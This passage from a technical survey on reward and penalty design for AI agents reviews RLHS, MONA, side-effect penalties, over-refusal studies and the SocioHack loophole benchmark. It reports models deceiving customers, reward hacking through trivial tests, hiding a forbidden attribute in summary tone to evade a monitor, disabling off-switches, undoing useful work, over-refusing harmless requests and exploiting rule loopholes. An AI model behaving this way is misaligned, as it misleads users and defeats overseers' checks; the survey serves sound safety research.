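A simulator can sometimes estimate a late consequence that nobody can calculate in advance. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation to train chatbots that advise people. Developers usually ask people to rate a chatbot's answer right after the conversation, when the raters can only predict whether the advice was good. The chatbot can raise its rating by making them too optimistic about the advice.

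In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a simulated customer makes a decision after each conversation, and a language model simulates the outcome. The evaluator sees this outcome before rating the chatbot. Similarly, training for the ticket agent would simulate next month's review as soon as the ticket closes, so the penalty would fall within the episode and not be weakened by delay.

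The main experiment simulates online shopping. In each conversation, the chatbot knows the features of three products and the customer doesn't. The customer buys one product or none. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet their requirement. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The researchers trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations for each task. A 70-billion-parameter model played the customer and the evaluator and simulated the outcomes.

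With immediate feedback, the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's satisfaction ratings rose during training while true utility fell below zero, meaning customers would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the chatbot correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The pattern was similar for restaurant recommendations and course advice. In an online study with human participants, hindsight training also improved satisfaction and utility.

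Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulator is inaccurate. If it is wrong about a product, its error doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. However, the chatbot can learn only about consequences the simulator includes. If a simulated review checked for a code but not for who had entered it, the ticket agent would learn to obtain a code from anyone.

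### Approval of single steps

Another approach is to stop training the agent on long-term consequences altogether. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent learns only from the reward for its current step, as if γ were 0. This reward includes an approval score, in which an overseer predicts how useful the step will be later on. The agent maximises

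r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval.

The overseer could give the ticket agent a score of −0.5 as soon as the agent skipped a check. It wouldn't matter how long a review took, because a later penalty would not influence that step. The designer must therefore include every compliance rule in the approval score.

Farquhar and colleagues' method aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward later. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning gave earlier steps credit for later rewards.

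In the first environment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward if the tests were valid and correct, and another if the code passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its code earned a high reward while failing many of the researchers' own tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code. The results were consistent across ten training runs per method.

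The second environment is closer to a compliance problem. A language model reviewed synthetic loan applications and was supposed to ignore one personal characteristic of the applicant. The model first rewrote each application without that characteristic, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that the characteristic predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

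Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey the characteristic through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more or less favourably. The monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the characteristic in the applications, the model's accuracy fell sharply, which shows that it was using the characteristic. The model trained with MONA didn't use the characteristic and made decisions about as well as is possible without it.

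This experiment doesn't show that the penalty taught the model to conceal the characteristic. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model was rewarded for mentioning the characteristic, but it still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was reluctant to mention the characteristic before training. The reward for correct decisions was enough to teach the model a hidden code.

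In the third environment, an agent in a grid world earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent could push both boxes in and earn the reward twice. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. With accurate approval scores, an agent that considered only the current step pushed in one box as intended, while agents with longer horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but over a range of horizons it still did so without blocking the camera.

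An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good long-term strategy that the overseer fails to recognise, and it can still exploit mistakes in the score for a single step. In the programming task, for example, it could hard-code the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 but present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

They also disagree with Liang and colleagues about whether to show evaluators what happened next. In a variant of the loan task, they based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The trained model learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hidden code returned. The simulated customer in RLHS also reads the chatbot's advice before acting, so the chatbot could influence it in a similar way. But the two groups tested different failures,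 and neither compared the methods on the same task. Immediate approval seems sufficient if the overseer can recognise a violation when it happens, as with a skipped identity check. Simulation is more useful when even a careful overseer can't tell whether an action is harmful until its consequences appear.

### Managers and workers

Some agents have a manager that chooses subtasks and a worker that carries them out, like the planner and executor in the earlier ticket example. Whether such an agent follows a rule can depend on which of the two receives the penalty.

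Suppose the ticket agent's manager can allot two or five minutes to each ticket, and each minute lowers the manager's reward by 0.05. If the worker skips the check, it closes 90% of tickets with either allotment. If it performs the check, it closes 70% in five minutes but only 40% in two. Both levels receive 1 for a closed ticket, and the penalty for skipping the check is 0.4.

| Who receives the penalty | Time the manager allots | What the worker does |
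|---|---|---|
| Worker only | 2 minutes | Skips the check |
| Manager only | 2 minutes | Skips the check |
| Both | 5 minutes | Performs the check |

If only the worker receives the penalty, it earns more by checking when it has five minutes (0.7 against 0.5) and by skipping the check when it has two (0.5 against 0.4). The manager earns 0.8 from a rushed ticket with no check and only 0.45 from a slower ticket with one, so it allots two minutes. If only the manager receives the penalty, the worker skips every check, and the manager can't prevent this by allowing more time. If both receive it, the manager earns 0.4 from a rushed ticket and 0.45 from a slower one, so it allots five minutes and the worker checks.

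A larger penalty for the worker alone can also solve the problem. If the penalty is above 0.5, the worker performs the check even when it has two minutes, and closes only 40% of tickets. The manager's reward for a rushed ticket then falls to 0.3, so the manager allots five minutes. But the manager learns to do this only because the worker's compliance reduces the number of closed tickets.

Which level receives the penalty by default depends on the design. In the options framework, a common form of hierarchical reinforcement learning, the manager's reward for a subtask is the total reward earned while the worker carries it out, including any penalties in the ordinary reward. In feudal designs, the worker receives a separate reward for progress towards the manager's subgoal, and the designer has to add any compliance penalty to that reward explicitly.

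Another option is to add everything together. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General Computer Control with Hierarchical Agents and Multi-Level Action Spaces*, describe an agent that operates desktop software. Its manager chooses a type of action, such as a mouse action or waiting, and its worker chooses the details. The total reward is

r = R_manager + α·R_worker − P

where α is the weight on the worker's reward and P combines penalties for things like repeating an action, waiting and stopping too early. If both levels learn from this total, neither can avoid a penalty by leaving the violation to the other. But the worker also receives a penalty when the manager decides to wait, which it can't prevent, and this makes it harder for the worker to learn from its own mistakes.

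### Writing a separate reward for each level

Rules can govern which subtask an agent does next or how it carries out that subtask. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) propose a separate reward for each. The reward for the manager, which chooses subtasks, can depend on the previous subtask, the current state and the next subtask. The reward for the worker, which carries them out, can depend on the state, the current subtask and the action. Each is added to the usual reward for completing the task or subtask.

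The researchers prove that separate rewards can express rules that an ordinary "flat" reward, which depends only on state and action, can't, such as a rule against delivering the same type of item twice in a row when the state doesn't record the last delivery. A designer could also solve this by adding the last delivery to the state, so the practical question is whether separate rewards are easier to write correctly.

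To test this, they asked GPT-4o to write reward functions from plain-language instructions for three simulated tasks. In a rescue task, the agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on the next, and avoid dangerous areas while carrying them. In a household task, it had to alternate between apples and eggs, and keep away from a stool when fetching or delivering an egg. In a cooking task, it had to chop vegetables in a given order. For each task and method, GPT-4o wrote 24 reward functions. The researchers discarded those that didn't run or that produced agents unable to complete the task.

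The table shows the share of the remaining agents that got the maximum score for following the instructions. The last column combines both levels with the task.

| Task | Reward | Choice of subtask | Execution | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Flat | 12.5% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Rescue | Separate | 76.9% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Household | Flat | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Household | Separate | 87.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
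| Cooking | Flat | 10.0% | – | 10.0% |
| Cooking | Separate | 92.9% | – | 92.9% |

A flat reward could in principle express the cooking rule, but only one of the flat reward functions did. GPT-4o had to infer from object positions which vegetable the agent was chopping, whereas the separate rewards could refer directly to a subtask such as "chop onion".

In the household task, agents trained with flat rewards were worse at avoiding the stool than agents trained only to complete the task, averaging −35.2 on this rule compared with −23.4. The flat rewards penalised being near the stool only at the moment the agent picked up or put down an egg, so the agent had no reason to avoid it on the way. Separate rewards raised the average to −3.8.

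Thirty people also watched videos of agents from two of the tasks and rated from 1 to 5 how well the agents followed the instructions. For delivering one type of supply at a time, agents with separate rewards averaged 4.76 and those with flat rewards averaged 2.42. For the chopping order, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. Both methods received similar ratings for avoiding dangerous areas.

These percentages come from small samples because few reward functions passed the filter. For example, the rescue task figures are consistent with 8 agents for flat rewards and 13 for separate ones. The researchers also assigned each rule to the level that could follow it, so the experiment doesn't test rules like the identity check, where one level can make compliance difficult for the other.

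### Does a manager help with late penalties?

A manager that decides once every 50 steps gives more weight to delayed penalties if it discounts once per decision. A penalty 500 steps away is then 10 decisions away, and at γ = 0.99 it keeps about 90% of its weight, compared with less than 1% if the manager discounts at every step. The manager in the study by Matthews and colleagues discounts at every step, so it doesn't have this advantage.

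Their experiment also tested whether a manager improves long-term planning. The manager, which they call the controller, receives a reward for exploring new parts of the NetHack dungeon. It sets weights on five rewards instead of choosing subtasks directly. These rewards are for exploring, returning to earlier levels, improving armour, eating and gaining experience. The worker maximises their weighted sum for 1 to 128 steps, and then the manager can choose new weights. The two levels have separate discount factors.

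During 40 billion steps of training, this agent learned more slowly than the alternatives at first, but overtook them after about 5 billion steps and reached a higher score. To find out why, the researchers ran shorter tests of 8 billion steps, keeping the worker's discount factor at 0.999 and varying the manager's. The manager's discount factor made little difference. Even with a value close to 0.99, the agent outperformed an ordinary one with γ = 0.9995. This suggests that the benefit did not come from the manager's long-term planning.

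Matthews and colleagues conclude that the manager helped mainly by trying more varied behaviour. Consistent with this, performance generally improved as they gave it more rewards to combine, while an earlier method that could choose only one reward at a time got worse. The evidence for this conclusion is indirect and comes from one game without compliance penalties, but it suggests that a designer shouldn't expect an agent to account for late penalties just because it has a manager.

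Letting the manager set the weights would also be risky if one of the worker's rewards were a compliance penalty. The manager can set any weight to zero. If its own reward measures only task performance, it will remove the penalty this way whenever violations help with the task. The designer would have to fix the penalty's weight or include the penalty in the manager's reward.

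## Satisfying the penalty without the intended behaviour

Even if the company detects and penalises every breach of its written rules, the ticket agent can avoid penalties without doing what the company wants. It can do nothing, stop before the difficult part of the job, undo its own useful work, or follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose.

### When an empty or short episode pays

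Most useful work carries some risk of an accidental breach. Suppose a ticket takes 20 steps, the agent has a 1% chance of breaking a rule by mistake at each step, and it closes 70% of the tickets it works on. With a reward of 1 for a closed ticket, an attempt is worth

0.7 − 20 × 0.01 × λ = 0.7 − 0.2λ

Doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent does better by ignoring the ticket when λ is above 3.5. This threshold falls as tasks get longer. At λ = 1, the agent works on a 20-step ticket but ignores any ticket that takes more than 70 steps. If the task reward is zero, any risk of a penalty makes inaction the best policy. This is why the theorem-proving model that Li and Shi trained with penalties alone stopped attempting proofs.

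An agent may also do the easy part of a job and then stop. Suppose a shift starts with 60 easy tickets, of which the agent closes 70% and breaks a rule on 1%. The other 40 are hard, and it closes 30% of them and breaks a rule on 10%. With λ = 5, the expected totals are:

| When the agent stops | Tickets closed | Breaches | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the easy tickets | 42 | 0.6 | 39 |
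| At the end of the shift | 54 | 4.6 | 31 |

The agent gets the most reward by ending the shift after the easy tickets. A manager who looked only at breaches per ticket would see the rate improve from 4.6% to 1%, although 40 customers got no help. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) cites a similar real case, in which a game-playing agent deliberately died before a level where points were harder to score at first.

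The company could penalise the agent for declining a ticket. At λ = 5, an attempt at a 20-step ticket is worth −0.3, so a penalty above 0.3 for declining would make the agent try. But the agent could avoid this penalty by sending the customer one message and giving up. If the company instead applies a penalty u to every ticket that stays open, including tickets the agent tried and failed to close, this has the same effect as raising the reward for closing a ticket from 1 to 1 + u. The agent then works on the ticket if u is above about 0.43.

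Several small penalties can add up to a large one. *RLNVR* (2025), which trains language models on unverified real-world feedback, describes a model penalised separately for copying text, repetition, lack of diversity, recognisable patterns and empty responses. The model learned to copy its prompt, then its instructions, and then any familiar text. Although copying was penalised, original writing risked several penalties at once. The researchers cut the penalties by 60–75% and recommend keeping the maximum total penalty below half the typical positive reward.

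Their figures are hard to interpret because the maximum total is given as 0.85 for both the system that failed and the corrected one. Positive rewards were typically between 0.1 and 0.8, so a total of 0.85 would also go against their recommendation. A limit on the total doesn't account for how likely each penalty is, which matters just as much in the ticket calculation.

### Over-refusal

A language model can avoid most safety penalties by refusing to answer. Several recent papers describe over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, as a common result of safety training. According to *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), models may reject harmless requests even when all the safety labels in their training data were correct.

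One explanation is that the model learns to base its refusals on the wrong features of a request. If it learns to refuse "write a step-by-step guide to stealing a car", it may also start to refuse harmless requests for step-by-step guides. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) calls the harmless wording in such examples a refusal trigger. To isolate these triggers, the researchers used GPT-4o to remove the openly harmful words from training prompts. In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests that the models refused were closer to the triggers than the ones they answered.

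A model trained only on harmful prompts and rewarded only for safety can earn the maximum reward by refusing everything. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) therefore adds harmless and ambiguous prompts, on which the model earns a reward by completing the task. The researchers found that separate rewards for safety and task completion gave a better trade-off than a single reward for all prompts. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, also add harmless prompts to keep the model from learning to refuse everything.

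Training models to reason before they answer has only partly solved the problem. Kim and Kumar gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters. The models' reasoning rarely explored a harmful interpretation, and when it did, the final answer tended to be less safe too. Kim and Kumar conclude that reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made. Refusing was the right response to every prompt, so this is only indirect evidence about over-refusal.

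A designer can also penalise over-refusal directly. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for models that handle both images and text, using the reward

R = w_s·(safety) + w_h·(helpfulness) − w_o·(over-refusal) + w_e·(efficiency)

Safety is 1 if the final answer is safe and 0 otherwise. Over-refusal is 1 if the model refuses a harmless request. In early experiments, when the weights on safety (w_s) and over-refusal (w_o) were roughly equal, the model swung between refusing too much and giving unsafe answers. The researchers concluded that w_s must be much larger than w_o.

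If a model could always recognise a harmful request, it could avoid both penalties at almost any weights. The conflict comes from requests it is unsure about. Suppose a request is harmful with probability h, and ignore the helpfulness and efficiency terms. The model earns more by refusing if

h > w_o / (w_s + w_o)

With equal weights, the model should refuse when h is above 50%. If w_s is ten times w_o, it should refuse when h is above about 9%. Making safety dominate may have stopped the swings, but it also favours refusing many requests that are probably harmless. The model in this study could ask the user clarifying questions, which can change h itself. Adjusting the weights only changes how the model acts on its uncertainty.

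*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's safe-completion reward, which multiplies helpfulness by safety. A bare refusal therefore earns little even though it is perfectly safe. A refusal can earn more if it includes an explanation and offers safe alternatives. For example, if a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and a safe general answer scores 0.6, the answer earns six times as much.

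Yuan and colleagues argue that training a model to either comply or refuse makes its response depend too much on how the user words a request. Using two different wordings, they asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. It fully answered one version and refused the other, which sounded more suspicious.

OpenAI's researchers then compared two of the company's models that differed only in safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The model trained with safe completions was safer on requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful use, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its answers were also more helpful, though the researchers measured helpfulness only among safe answers. They report a similar pattern for GPT-5 and o3, but those models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI had also relaxed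 its policy to allow general information that its models used to refuse to give.

### Penalties on side effects

A rule can penalise only the harms that its author thought of. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. A program checked each run for success and for unauthorised actions, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. Unauthorised actions occurred in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions and 8.4% on the others, so many of these actions may have been misunderstandings.

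Instead of listing every possible harm, a designer can penalise the agent for changing the world more than necessary. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward as

r − β·d(s; s′)

where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β is the penalty weight. They want an agent that walks around a vase when the detour is short, but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette. The penalty must therefore outweigh the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large reward for the omelette.

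Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is based on what the agent can no longer do. Let R(x; y) describe how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there, γ_rᴺ if the trip takes N steps, and 0 if the trip is impossible. (γ_r is a discount factor just for this measure.) The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

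where the sum runs over every state y and |S| is the number of states. With γ_r = 1, an action that makes five of ten reachable states permanently unreachable has a deviation of 0.5. A simpler measure asks only whether the agent can return to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next hundred.

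Turner and colleagues use a more general measure, called attainable utility preservation. The designer chooses some auxiliary reward functions, which needn't have anything to do with the task. For each one, the agent estimates Q_i(s, a), the most reward it could earn from then on if it took action a in state s. The penalty compares this with the result of doing nothing, written ∅:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

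The agent's reward is then

r(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where scale(s) is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅). For the ticket agent, the auxiliary tasks might include issuing refunds, exporting account histories and updating addresses. Deleting an account would make all of these impossible for that customer, so it would incur a large penalty even if no rule mentioned deletion.

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its off-switch keeps abilities it would otherwise lose. If the penalty covered only losses, disabling the switch would not be penalised. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making useful changes.

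### How an agent undoes its own work

The choice of baseline determines which changes count as side effects. Using the starting state, the most obvious baseline, gives the agent a reason to stop anything in its surroundings from changing. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Because eating the sushi is irreversible, an agent with this baseline can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

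A designer can compare the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. If a customer would have eaten a plate of sushi anyway, the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen. But the agent may then undo its own useful work to reduce the penalty, which is called offsetting. Suppose a vase will fall off a conveyor belt and break unless the agent rescues it for a reward of 50. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every step. If the penalty is 1 per step and 18 steps remain, the agent earns 50 − 18 = 32 by leaving the vase safe. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks after three steps, it earns 50 − 3 = 47.

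The ticket agent could do the same by unlocking a customer's account, collecting the reward for the closed ticket, and locking the account again. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, notes that such a baseline gives an agent an incentive to reverse its earlier actions even if reversing them causes harm.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at just the last step. The agent then receives one penalty, when it rescues the vase. From then on, the baseline contains an intact vase, so breaking it would not reduce the penalty.

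This baseline can miss delayed harm. When the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. The solution is to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing for several more steps, both with and without its last action beforehand. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch example, the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on. At their discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 when comparing just one step ahead and 250 when comparing with an actual shutdown.

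When a penalty compares an agent's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing, doing nothing must also be harmless. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The agent therefore incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car while driving, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

### Tests of side-effect penalties

Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, where a penalty with a badly chosen baseline led to worse behaviour than no penalty. Scores ranged from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the best behaviour. In the sushi world, an agent without a side-effect penalty scored 0.8, while one with relative reachability and the starting-state baseline scored 0. In the vase world, an agent without a penalty scored 0.98, while one with discounted relative reachability and the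 inaction baseline scored 0.

In a third world, an agent could reach its goal faster by pushing a box into a corner, where it would be stuck forever. Without a penalty, the agent took this shortcut. Relative reachability and attainable utility both prevented it, and with the stepwise baseline they also kept the agent from taking the sushi and breaking the vase. However, the researchers chose the penalty weight β separately for each world and penalty, using a performance score that the agent couldn't see and that a designer in the real world wouldn't have.

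Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards. With the stepwise baseline and a perfect model of the next nine steps, the agent avoided the side effect in all five. A version without the model disabled its off-switch because it compared only one step ahead. In the box world, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the side effect, which suggests that actions that damage one ability tend to damage many others.

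The penalty could also stop the agent from finishing. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could earn no more auxiliary reward. The penalty for finishing therefore equalled the scale, which made the total reward for reaching the goal 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never reached the goal.

It wasn't clear whether these methods would work in larger worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules and a small disturbance can spread. Its designers thought both methods needed more research before anyone could use them there. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) then applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward, because learning to estimate many random ones would have taken far too much data.

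Later researchers have kept parts of the approach. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline to avoid penalising the same action repeatedly, but penalises only negative effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lets the designer replace the Q-values with any scoring function, and adjusts λ while the agent operates. Its statistical guarantee covers only the long-run rate of bad outcomes, as an average limit on violations does.

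For a language agent with access to a company's software, "doing nothing" is easy to define as not making the next tool call. It is harder to estimate how that call would affect everything the agent could do later. Many legitimate actions, such as sending a required notice, are also irreversible. A company that knows which records the agent may change would probably do better to check directly for unauthorised changes.

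### Obeying the letter of the rules

An agent can also obey every written rule and still defeat their purpose. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studies this with SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For the 32 historical systems, the researchers took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 are synthetic, with planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell the synthetic ones in invented worlds.

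The model sees the regulation, the scoring rules and a list of patches, which are extra rules that close loopholes found earlier. Nobody asks it to look for loopholes. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model writes several plans for achieving a high score under the rules.
2. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out the consequences from written descriptions of how the system behaves, and calculates a score. The model in training can't see the list of actions or these descriptions.
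3. A plan that breaks a patch earns a reward of 0. A valid plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more depending on its rank among the other valid plans.
4. The program updates the model and adds a new patch for every loophole that a plan exploited.

This reward creates strong pressure to find new strategies, because an honest plan that gets the same score each time can't keep earning the bonus for beating the previous best score.

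The researchers compared the model's plans with the amendments that regulators had adopted. Recall is the share of amendments for which the model found the corresponding loophole, and precision is the share of the model's strategies that matched an amendment. They trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and compared it with three methods that used the same number of attempts without training. One only sampled plans, one showed the model the growing list of patches, and one evolved its prompts by combining and changing them.

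| Method | Historical recall | Historical precision | Synthetic recall | Fictional recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling without training | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Prompting with patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolving prompts | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the historical rules, but the untrained model already found more than half of the loopholes, and training added 7.5 percentage points. The historical loopholes are also publicly documented, so they may have been in the model's earlier training data. On the fictional rules, where memory should help less, training led to lower recall than plain sampling. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the loopholes in those systems being concentrated in one place, so that a long search adds little.

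Training on the historical rules seemed to teach something general. The best version of the model from that training beat direct training on the synthetic and fictional rules by more than 15 percentage points, although choosing the best version probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. Four other open models also found between 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes after the same training.

Common safeguards did little to prevent this. Models often refused when the researchers asked directly about weaknesses in the rules, but almost never refused when the task was to maximise a score. As with o3's inconsistent answers about fireworks, refusal depended on the wording of the request. When the researchers asked the trained model to review its own strategies, it identified only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

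### Why larger penalties didn't stop the search

SocioHack's scoring rules penalize bad outcomes, for example by deducting points when a platform suspends the user's account. Liu and colleagues multiplied these penalties by 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 20 and repeated the training on all 32 historical systems. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on recall. Even when the penalties were 20 times their original size, the model found most of the loopholes.

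This makes sense if the successful strategies never triggered the penalties, because multiplying a penalty of zero by 20 still gives zero. In r − λc, λ does not affect the reward for behaviour where c is 0, even if the designer wanted to prevent that behaviour.

SocioHack's reward calculation may also have contributed. Because part of the reward depends on rank, a larger penalty affects the reward only if it changes the plans' order or which plans beat the best score so far. A plan with a heavily penalised outcome still earns at least 0.5 if it breaks no patch. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of large penalties than one might expect from a factor of 20.

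The researchers also tried to restrict the training itself in three of the historical systems. Making the model's sampling less random had the strongest effect, reducing average recall from 0.70 to 0.57. Other methods, such as keeping the model close to its original version, changed little.

Patching loopholes did not stop the model from finding new ones. In five systems, the researchers trained for 100 rounds instead of 10, and the model found between 12 and 65 new loopholes in each, although the best scores usually came early. Some later plans used the same mechanism as earlier ones, reworded to fit the patches. Liu and colleagues think this happened because many patches blocked a particular way of scoring points without fixing the underlying problem.

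But the results also suggest that the patches became very restrictive, since no plans passed in the final round in four of the five systems. The patches may have closed nearly every loophole, or they may have ruled out legitimate plans too. A company that keeps adding rules has to check for both possibilities.

The study's main limitation is that Gemini 3 Flash both simulated the outcomes and judged whether a strategy matched a real amendment. It agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 matching decisions, and human reviewers accepted 89.8% of a sample of its translations from plans into actions. These checks support its reading of the text, but don't test whether a strategy would work against a real regulator or court. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism and don't estimate real-world damage. They suggest that regulators could use the method to test new rules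 before adopting them, with experts checking the results.

### When a reward cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call an imperfect reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise its expected return while lowering the expected return of the true reward (*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*). Their main theorem applies to any finite decision problem in which the agent can vary its behaviour slightly in every direction, including by randomising. In such problems, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

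Expected return is linear in a policy's visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of visit counts along which the return increases. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in the visit counts increases the return under one and decreases it under the other.

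Suppose the true cost of a skipped identity check is 0.5, but the company sets λ to 0.6. Consider two policies for the ticket agent:

| Policy | Tickets closed | True value | Reward at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip 10% of checks | 72% | 0.670 | 0.660 |
| Always check, but abandon 5% of tickets | 66.5% | 0.665 | 0.665 |

Abandoning tickets earns more reward than skipping checks, but skipping checks would be slightly better for the company. So even this small error makes the reward hackable. It does no harm if training finds the best policy, because always checking and never abandoning a ticket earns the most reward and is also best for the company.

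Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. However, their theorem still applies if the agent chooses only among policies whose reward is close to the best possible, or only among almost deterministic policies.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a developer would worry about. It assumes a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. Under the looser definition, the reward with λ = 0.6 in the ticket example would not count as hackable, since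 the policy that scores highest is also the best one for the company.

### Adding penalties one at a time

Companies often add a penalty each time they find a new problem. The theorem implies that a partial list of penalties can't guarantee that a higher reward means a better outcome, unless the reward ranks every policy correctly or the agent can choose from only a limited set of policies.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the limited case with a robot that cleans three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, it earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would prefer the reverse. Rewarding it for the bedroom as well removes this conflict, even though the kitchen still earns nothing. In this example, rooms can safely be left out of the reward as long as their total value to the owner is no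 more than that of any single room included.

The same arithmetic applies to penalties. If three breaches each cause harm of 1 and the agent can only commit each one or not, penalising two of them at 1 each is enough to stop it from preferring a more harmful outcome to a less harmful one. But if the third breach causes harm of 3, the agent would rather commit it than either of the others. If the agent can randomise, the penalties fail even when all three breaches cause equal harm, because it would prefer always committing the unpenalised breach to slightly raising the probability of a penalised one.

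Skalse and colleagues claimed that a useful unhackable reward always exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not lie on a single straight line. Suppose the ticket agent's policies differ only in the share of checks they skip. As that share increases, any reward then rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant, so an unhackable reward must either give the true ranking or treat all the policies the same.

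A correct new penalty can make the outcome worse by pushing the agent towards a more harmful behaviour. Suppose the ticket agent can also enter the verification code itself, which satisfies the written rule that every ticket must have a code. It closes 89% of tickets this way. The company's loss is 0.3 for each skipped check but 0.5 for each false one, because a false record also misleads later staff.

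| Procedure | Reward before penalty | Reward with a penalty of 0.3 for skipping | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the check | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Enter the code itself | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Perform the check | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

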